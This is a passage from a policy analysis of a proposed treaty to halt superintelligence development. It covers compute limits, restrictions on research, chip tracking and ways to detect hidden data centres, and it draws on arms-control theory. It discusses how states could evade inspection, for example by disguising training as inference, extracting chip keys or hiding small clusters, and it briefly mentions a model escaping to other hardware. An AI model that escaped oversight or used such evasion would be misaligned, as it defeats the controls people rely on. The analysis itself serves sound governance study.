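A fixed limit on computation allows more capable models every year that algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, about as much as the largest models of 2025 used, will need only 10²⁴ after ln(100)/ln(g) years.

The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques provides some extra time. Developers may not use newly invented methods in any run above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors would see such methods in the code. Someone with a forbidden algorithm would have to either hide a larger run or wait until 10²² FLOP was enough, which takes twice as long.

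| Yearly improvement, g | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. It is an average, based on how much less computation the whole field has needed over time to reach the same performance. Some estimates of general progress are as high as sixfold. MIRI thinks recent data show a trend much faster than threefold but gives no number.

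Developers may catch up with a particular model faster than the field progresses on average, because they can copy published methods and train their models on the leader's output. The sixtyfold row is an example of very rapid catching up, not an average for the field. The speed of catching up is relevant to the table because the table concerns when somebody could reproduce today's leading models within the limit. It is less useful for predicting when somebody could build an ASI, since there is no ASI to copy.

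Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. One more invention of that size would reduce the 4.2 years in the table to 2.4, and inspectors might get no warning.

The limit on the size of unmonitored clusters would also have to fall. If progress is threefold a year, after two and a half years a single H100 could do work that takes sixteen today. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so after about three and a half to four and a half years the treaty would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

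Parties could instead lower the training limit every year. Miotti's treaty requires an annual review for this purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel test new models and lower the limit whenever a new model matches an earlier one's performance with less computation. This would help for a while, but if the computation needed for a given performance fell to a third each year, the limit would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² in about four years and to 10²⁰ in about eight. By then it would forbid a great deal of harmless computing.

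For a 10²⁴ limit to keep today's largest models out of reach for twenty years, the parties would have to hold algorithmic progress to about 26% a year (first row of the table). The need to slow algorithmic progress is the main argument for restricting research as well as chips.

### Restricting research

Limits on computing would slow research somewhat. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues past innovations and calculates how many of them researchers could have developed under various caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because many useful ideas needed little computation, and researchers under a cap could use computation more economically or run their hardware for longer.

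The effect may grow as experiments get bigger. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation that needs significant computing will use about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The MIRI draft's limits would hinder such work. But the draft caps each training run, not a researcher's total, so a patient team could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP through many small experiments.

The draft therefore directly restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, better ways to make AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which scientists could do under supervision, and prohibited research, which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. They could add brain-inspired methods if those seemed likely to lead to ASI.

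Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they hope the ban can be narrow and cause negligible harm outside AI. The ban includes chip design because a hidden data centre with more efficient chips would need less electricity and be harder to find. This makes their hope doubtful, because better AI chips also make existing models cheaper to run, including those that doctors and scientists use.

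The boundaries are also unclear in places. The article on research mentions training methods, while the commentary says the ban should extend to advances in inference. Better prompting or using more computation per answer can make an existing model considerably more capable without changing its weights. AI would keep improving during the halt if the ban left out these techniques, but including them might mean that a great many ordinary software developers were doing restricted research.

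The ban would be useful even if it worked only partly. If it cut progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, models within the 10²⁴ limit would take 11 years instead of four to match today's largest models. That is still much less than the decades Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last.

### Objections to a computation limit

Critics object that computation is a poor measure of danger. A developer with good data and algorithms can train a better model than a careless rival who uses far more computation. Models can also gain abilities from training after the initial run and from the computation they use while answering, in ways that researchers do not understand well.

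MIRI accepts all this and says it would rather limit abilities directly. But a model's abilities become apparent only after training, whereas developers can estimate how much computation a training run will use before they start it, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities cannot detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

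This is a reasonable defence of using computation to decide which runs to stop, but it doesn't show that runs below the limit are safe. Computation would become a more reliable measure if the research ban worked, because a model's ability would then depend mainly on it. The MIRI draft also lets its technical staff test models trained under the limit. If the results were alarming, the head of that staff could immediately lower the limit for thirty days. Keeping it there longer would require the agreement of both the United States and China.

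Another objection is that models above the limit already exist. *Summary* says developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. A ban on building more might seem pointless, and a little unfair to countries that have none. Scher and colleagues reply that they are trying to prevent ASI, and that they did not think the models of 2025 were dangerous enough to justify taking them away. This reply gets weaker with each new generation of models. A treaty signed later would leave more capable systems in circulation, so if states are going to sign at all, they have a good reason to sign early.

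A long halt might also lead to a dangerous build-up of hardware. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every two years, there would be 32 times as many after a decade. A country that abandoned the treaty could then finish a computation in under two weeks that would have taken a year at the start.

The draft tries to prevent this by letting the United States and China jointly cap the number of AI chips made each year at enough to replace old ones and modestly expand approved uses. AI chips typically last a few years, so a cap would soon affect how many exist. The ban on better designs would also keep new chips from getting faster. Together these rules could largely solve the problem, but the cap is optional, the draft gives no figure for it, and chipmakers would lobby hard against it.

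Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the existing chips and dismantling the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to react. The researchers rejected the idea because the world would lose the benefits of today's AI, and because they expect inspectors to be able to track chips and check how owners use them.

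### Licences, speed limits and short pauses

One way to slow development is to require licences that become harder to get as models get larger. *Taking control* would require developers below its cap to provide positive evidence that their systems are safe, and Miotti would require safeguards such as outside audits, information security and risk assessments from 10²¹ FLOP upwards. Licences could stop careless companies and give governments early warning of large projects. But they would not stop a careful company from building an ASI unless there were also a cap, and officials would be relying on safety tests that nobody yet knows how to make reliable.

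Licences could also expire. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that perform only a set amount of training or inference before they need new permission. If that amount were small, a regulator could turn off a model by refusing to renew the licence. This would be useful in an emergency, unless the model had already escaped to other hardware. It would not stop anyone from training a more dangerous model while the licences lasted.

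A speed limit restricts how fast a model can run, and so how much work it can do in a day. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is about the peak output of 100,000 H100s. By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, it also matches 100,000 human brains. If software became as efficient as the brain, a single model could do the work of a large research institute without breaking the limit. A much lower limit would do more to slow automated research but would also disrupt popular services that answer millions of people at once.

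A pause can have a fixed end or depend on what rivals do. In Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure*, the American government asks companies, including foreign ones that do business in the United States or use chips made there, to pause new runs that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same, warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse, and introduces licensing within about a year. This is close to the conditional offer that Katzke and Futerman recommend. The pause would have interrupted almost no runs in 2025, when the largest used about 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI found in 2024, they would reach the limit after about a year and a half.

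Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, but might not be long enough to make ASI safe. A treaty for a short pause would also have to restrict research. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, they would be about 240 times as efficient after five years. As soon as the pause ended, developers could then build models much more capable than any that safety researchers had been able to study.

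Scher and colleagues disagree with people who would delay a pause until AI is closer to being dangerous, arguing that nobody can tell when that will be. They also point out that once a model can do AI research by itself, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train.

### Starting and ending the halt

The MIRI draft includes a plan for reaching a halt in stages, which Scher and colleagues offer as a possibility, not a recommendation. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips within their own borders. Next, they would set up secure channels between officials, tell each other once a year about their most powerful systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before the full agreement took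 effect. The dialogue and incident channel that the two countries agreed to in 2026 fit the early stages of this plan.

The treaty text gives states 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, but according to an appendix, the smallest groups are expected to take two years. Negotiators would have to choose between a deadline that states are likely to miss and a longer one during which chips could disappear.

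The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have had years of success in alignment, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and experts agree that the methods would work on an ASI. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development cautiously. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

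None of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles. The articles provide for a review conference every three years and let the United States and China change the text by consensus, so either country could keep the halt indefinitely by refusing to agree. This protects the treaty from an impatient government, but a country that believed ASI had become safe might have no way to proceed except to leave. To do so, it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

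Miotti would let an international agency lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build ASI safely itself. That avoids a national veto, but the agency would be judging its own work, and its scientists might be eager to begin.

The conditions for ending a halt may also be hard to meet while it lasts. Alignment researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems far more capable than any they were allowed to build. They could study existing models and apply for exemptions to train others for safety tests. But Bostrom's argument for pausing late depends on the idea that researchers learn most from the real system. If he is right, a halt that begins early could last a very long time without producing the evidence needed to end it.

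## Finding and monitoring AI chips

A ban on large training runs works only if inspectors know where the AI chips are and what their owners are doing with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking how declared chips are used. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips developers use to train most AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats of human extinction. They think the parties to a treaty could track new chips and control declared ones today, but that a determined state might be able to hide many of the chips it already has.

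### Tracking new chips

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, or the machines and parts needed for them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only manufacturer of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that fabricate leading AI chips. (Scher is also the first author of the MIRI draft.)

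Inspectors could register each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it arrived at a declared site. The parties would normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside the treaty, and would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these measures sufficient for now. If tracking failed, the parties could halt all production of new AI chips. A secret factory seems unlikely in the next few years because plants that make frontier chips are so large and complicated.

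Koopmanschap and Barten assess only the engineering, and the politics may be harder. China claims Taiwan, so agreeing on who inspects TSMC would be awkward. China also wants to make its own chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that American sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China do not seem to have weakened that effort. As Chinese factories produce more of the world's AI chips, more of the tracking will depend on Beijing's cooperation.

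Chips can also go missing after they leave the factory. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from the cases that investigators discovered. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some risky shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

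This record is discouraging, but it comes from controls that one country imposed on another. Under a treaty, China would have to help catch smugglers. That would make private smuggling much harder, although it would not help if the Chinese government itself was buying the smuggled chips.

### Locating the chips that already exist

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with a simple method. Each country would report where its AI chips are, and inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. The technology for this exists, and they think inspections could begin within a year if governments wanted them. They also suggest moving chips into a small number of large sites, which chip owners could share, so that inspectors have fewer places to watch.

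Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip must be no more than 150 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. Several servers in different places can narrow the location further. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

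Feldgoise and his colleagues compared pings with GPS, with inspections in person, by video and by mail, and with several other options. They concluded that only pings and in-person inspections were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a version of pings that needs only new software as feasible and relatively cheap.

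A treaty would require more precise tracking than export controls do. Pings that locate a chip to within 20 miles can usually show which country it is in, but a circle with that radius covers about 1,250 square miles. An owner could move chips from a declared data centre to a hidden one across the city without the pings revealing it, so inspectors would still need cameras or regular visits.

The method also depends on the key staying secret, because another device could use an extracted key to answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist an advanced state with physical access, and expect a sufficiently secure system to take two to four years. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical peculiarities instead of a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but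 only in small tests.

### Tracking rules and products in 2026

The United States may soon require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to impose this requirement. It is not yet law, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Companies could comply through inspections, written assurances or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A written assurance from a company is much weaker evidence than an inspection.

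The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. But on 30 November it announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, will have to install its Fleet Intelligence software so that American officials can check the identity and location of their chips.

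TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. The software collects data from servers and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it can cryptographically verify only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips as genuine, which excludes the H100. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations.

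These measures are useful practice for a treaty, but China would be unlikely to accept an American company's cloud service as an impartial inspector. It would also worry that a tracking system could be used to switch off its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill of that name and claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes shows only that the bill does not require them.

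Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that smugglers could route pings through other networks or turn them off, and that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. The point about routing is weak because a detour makes a reply slower, so a chip could seem farther away than it is but not closer, unless somebody had stolen its key. A chip that stopped replying would give inspectors a reason to visit. But Hoefer is right about users. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any, and the Commerce Department introduced a rule against some of this remote use in November 2026. Treaty inspectors would have to find out what chips were doing as well as where they were.

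### Checking what declared chips are doing

The most reliable check is to turn the chips off. An inspector can confirm that a chip is drawing no power without knowing anything about its software, and in a large data centre, power to every chip can be cut from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could stop violations at declared sites even if every more sophisticated method failed. But most halt proposals would let people keep using at least some existing models, which need chips to run, so the other methods try to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training.

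One approach is to measure the chips from outside, since training and inference differ in how much power chips draw and how much data they exchange. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could disguise training as inference if it accepted some loss of speed. They suggest letting inspectors briefly read the code of an approved task while recording its power consumption. After that, inspectors would only need to check that the pattern of power consumption stayed the same.

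A more promising version restricts the connections between chips. Training a model on many chips usually requires passing large updates between them continually, whereas a chatbot's answers contain very little data. Inspectors could divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones outside it. The pods could still serve customers but would be hard to combine for a training run. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with small changes to existing equipment and without showing anyone their code. The slow connections would hinder services that send a lot of data, such as video generators, and new training methods that need less communication might get around the limits.

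Whether pods are small enough depends on the limit. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak, a pod of 128 would reach 10²³ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on retraining an existing model, in a little over three weeks. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Inspectors enforcing that draft would need smaller pods or additional checks. A single pod would take about 600 years to reach a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

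Inspectors can also re-run some of the chips' work. The operator keeps a log of what its chips have done and saves copies of the model along the way. Inspectors choose parts of the log at random, repeat those calculations on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. If 1% of the log's segments were false and re-running a false segment always exposed it, checking 300 random segments would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching the operator. This would take very little computing if each segment was short.

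The inspectors must then add up the verified work and show that the chips had too little time left to break the treaty. Baker and others call this compute accounting. At the same 40% of peak, 10,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 0.8% of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time to rule it out. For 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99.9%. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to check, because 10,000 chips could not reach it in a year even if they were used for nothing else.

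Re-running is not ready for use. Computers that repeat the same calculation can get slightly different results, and a cheat might design data or code to pass the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, lists tests for such data and code as an unsolved problem.

Finally, engineers could build the monitoring into the chips or attach it to them. One design puts a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does, restrict which other chips it communicates with, or make it stop when a licence expires. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a simple version could be ready in one to two years, plus another year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips. Building equally secure controls into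 the AI chips might take three to five years, and the new chips would then take more than a year to make up most of the world's supply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by states as an open problem.

| Method | How soon it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Within a year | States must let inspectors in |
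| Slow connections between small groups of chips | Soon, with modified equipment | A group may be large enough to break a low limit |
| Power measurements | Sensors and methods of analysis need development | Training can resemble inference |
| Re-running logged work | Needs research and computers that both sides trust | Inspectors need access to code |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Two to three years | Each side must trust the device |
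| Controls inside new chips | Three to five years, then time to replace old chips | States may find ways to tamper with them |

The dates are rough estimates that Scher and Thiergart made in November 2024. Some of this development could have been finished in the two years since if governments had paid for it.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance. Three are technical: features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each method could catch cheating that the others missed. But Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get round the technical methods until much more research is done, so inspectors would at first have to rely on physical access and on people.

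Baker and colleagues' methods are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the MIRI draft's limit. A treaty with a limit that low would need techniques for much smaller projects.

### Protecting commercial and military secrets

A company's code can reveal how it designs and trains its models, and a rival with a copy of a model's weights would have the model itself. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments might one day guard this information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Even a list of data centres might help an enemy choose targets. As Coe and Vaynman argued about earlier arms control, a state may refuse inspections that would prove its compliance if the same inspections would also make it vulnerable.

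Most designs aim to show inspectors whether an operator is complying without revealing the underlying information. In the re-running scheme, the operator would send its code and data to a small cluster of computers under joint guard. The cluster would report only whether the log was correct and whether the work broke the rules. Devices that read the traffic between chips could likewise report only the results of their analysis. If these designs worked, China could learn that an American laboratory was complying without learning how good its models were. That would address Armstrong and colleagues' worry that seeing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous.

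The difficulty is getting both sides to trust the same computers. China would suspect chips designed in America, and America would suspect any that China had altered. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Baker and colleagues want a way to scan a finished chip and check that its circuits match a published design, but list this too as a problem for research.

Until such computers exist, the parties can choose methods that reveal less. Nobody has to read code to count chips, slow the connections between them or switch them off. Pings show a chip's rough location without an inspector visiting, and their low accuracy is partly an advantage because it reveals less. But these methods are cruder and would interfere more with legitimate work. A halt that switched off most large clusters would expose fewer secrets than a slow-down in which laboratories kept training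 and inspectors had to examine each run, so a stricter treaty might be easier to accept in this respect.

Military sites would be especially difficult to monitor. Armed forces will want AI chips for purposes the treaty permits, and they will not want foreign inspectors near them. But exempting military bases would give cheats an obvious place to violate the treaty. One compromise might be to keep military chips in a few separate buildings with slow network connections, where inspectors could count the chips without seeing anything else. Because the limit of sixteen H100s is so low, even this might require armed forces to open many more buildings than they would like.

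Monitoring could also give somebody too much power. Whoever controlled a licensing system for all the world's AI chips could spy on the chips' owners or shut down an opponent's computers. Baker and colleagues therefore want several parties to approve any enforcement action, and would limit monitoring to large-scale computing. But monitoring only large-scale computing is hard to combine with a limit low enough to cover a rack or two of chips.

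### Looking for hidden facilities

All these checks apply to chips that inspectors know about. To find others, investigators would start with sales records and company documents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million or so belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

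A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has located sites holding about 3 million AI chips, only 15% of the total. It looked only for large facilities and used only public sources, so governments could do considerably better, especially if a treaty required owners to answer questions. But even a million missing chips would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each, and the estimated 450,000 that smugglers took to China would fill 45.

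Satellites can find large computing sites because computers produce a lot of heat. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, as much as thousands of homes, and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. This equipment stands out because the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and just 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres in the United States have a cooling tower. Smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

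A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer fits this pattern. His program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test does not show exactly where detection fails. This single, small study used public images, and intelligence agencies probably have better ones. The detection rate also does not measure how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centres, and inspectors would have to visit those false alarms.

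Electricity records have similar limits. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which was probably an undercount. Inspectors could plausibly visit that many. But there were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Even at 10 megawatts, a data centre can resemble a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The records are also useful only if the local power company hands them over.

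Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that. If a state concealed a site, they do not think inspectors could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would still be difficult. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about searching for buildings and suggest it may work above about 50,000 chips. They would rely mainly on tracking chips, partly because developers are learning to spread training over several sites. Ten sites of 1,000 chips each might then do nearly as much work as one site of 10,000, while each looked like an ordinary office.

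More efficient chips would make the search harder, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research on them. If a new chip did twice as much work with the same electricity, a 10-megawatt site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

A published model's weights sometimes contain evidence of the chips used to train it. Developers set the weights to random numbers before training, and the way a chip generates those numbers can leave traces in the finished model. According to Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*, the American researcher Will Depue found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts, in six models from four Chinese companies. He exactly reproduced 445 rows of one DeepSeek model's starting weights on a Blackwell chip but could not on an H100. His method also correctly identified the hardware behind 24 models whose developers had disclosed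 it.

This does not prove that anyone smuggled the chips, since the companies might have rented them abroad. The method also needs the model's weights, which a secret project would not publish. It could help inspectors check declared models, but a treaty could not depend on it to find hidden sites.

### How quickly hidden chips could break a limit

The next table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach three limits, again assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip. The first is the MIRI draft's limit for retraining existing models, the second is its limit for training new ones, and the third is the limit in *Keep the Future Human*.

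| H100s | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 4 weeks | 9½ months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 9½ months |

A site near the limit of satellite detection could therefore break the MIRI draft's ban on new models in about three days. Inspectors would probably learn about the run only after it was over, if at all. The ban on retraining would be even harder to enforce by looking for buildings, because a container of 100 chips could break it in a month. A limit of 10²⁷ would give inspectors nearly eight years to find a site of 10,000 chips. But they would have less than ten months to find one of 100,000, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a site of that size either.

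Suppose the parties wanted at least a year to find any hidden site. They would need a limit of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they were confident of finding every site above 10,000 chips, and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if they were confident only above 100,000. MIRI chose a far lower limit than either because nobody knows how much computation an ASI needs. Miotti's proposed treaty of 2023 had a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a plan Miotti published with colleagues in 2025 raised it to 10²⁷, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's list of proposals.

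Raising the limit would reduce a cheat's advantage, but it wouldn't make a hidden site any less capable. In a year, 10,000 H100s could train a model with about 30 times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, whatever the treaty permitted. With a limit of 10²⁴, the cheat could use more than 100 times as much computation as anyone could legally use for a new model. With a limit of 10²⁷, law-abiding developers could train larger models than the cheat, so there would be less reason to hide. Cheating would also be easier to detect than under a stricter limit, but developers could legally build more dangerous models, and everyone would be closer to ASI.

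Better algorithms would gradually remove the loose limit's advantage. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will need about 10²⁶ in two years. The parties could lower the limit to match, but 10,000 hidden chips could then exceed it in less than ten months instead of eight years. Otherwise, a developer with a licence could legally train the same model.

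A strict treaty might still be verifiable, but verification would have to depend on counting chips. The MIRI draft would require the owner of 17 H100s to declare them, and satellites cannot find 17 H100s in an office. If the owner didn't declare them, inspectors might still discover them by noticing that a factory had made 17 more chips than anyone had declared. The records would have to be very accurate, since an error of 0.05% in a count of 20 million is 10,000 chips.

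If inspectors controlled all new production, the danger from hidden chips would be greatest soon after the treaty began, because AI chips typically last only a few years and a hidden site could not replace those that failed. The danger could still grow if better algorithms made the surviving chips more useful faster than they wore out. Starting a register earlier would reduce the number of chips that could disappear before the treaty. Scher and Thiergart include tracking chips among the measures that need to begin early, and states could do so without first agreeing on a limit.

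## Verifying limits on dual-use research

Even a perfect register of AI chips would not show inspectors which ideas researchers were testing on a few machines of their own. A treaty that restricts research has to control work that is much harder to see than a data centre, and nearly all of that work has legitimate uses. States have faced similar problems with missiles, satellites, chemicals and germs, and have solved some of them.

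### Why some technologies are easier to control

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, including the ships and rockets that states have managed to limit, so dual use alone cannot explain why arms control fails. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the outcome depends largely on two features of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could turn a civilian version into a weapon. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

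If military and civilian uses look alike, a treaty needs more inspection. If the technology is everywhere, inspection is more dangerous, because people who come to check one thing will see a great deal else. The two features give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range missiles since about 1970) | Limits are possible with little or no inspection (warships) |
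| **Hard to tell apart** | Limits are possible with intrusive inspection (nuclear fuel) | Worst prospects (drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites) |

Missiles show how a technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. American analysts could not tell Soviet missiles from the rockets that launched satellites, so the United States demanded inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

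The superpowers tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the late 1970s both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies themselves. Only two cases fall into the easiest group and five into the hardest, so there is little evidence about either extreme. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that politics matters. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises a later book in which Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree.

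### Why inspection can make things worse

The danger of inspection is central to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to detect it. Without inspectors, an agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the attempt. S is the total gain from having an agreement, which the rival can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off a state is if it arms successfully than if its rival catches and punishes it, k is the cost of trying, and δ is a discount for having to wait.

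Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 1, k is 0.1 and the discount is negligible. The rival then needs a one in three chance of detecting each attempt if G is 5, and a 78% chance if G is 9. If G is above 11, even certain detection is not enough, because the attempt may succeed before the rival can respond. States that think ASI would be decisive will put G very high, so they would need to check often enough that a cheat had little chance of finishing between checks.

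Inspectors raise τ, but they may also learn how to attack the state they are inspecting. If they learn too much, the inspecting state may do better by breaking the agreement and attacking. Coe and Vaynman conclude that for some pairs of rivals, no level of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough.

Iraq is their most troubling example. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. Other countries could not be sure of its motive, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. But the great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

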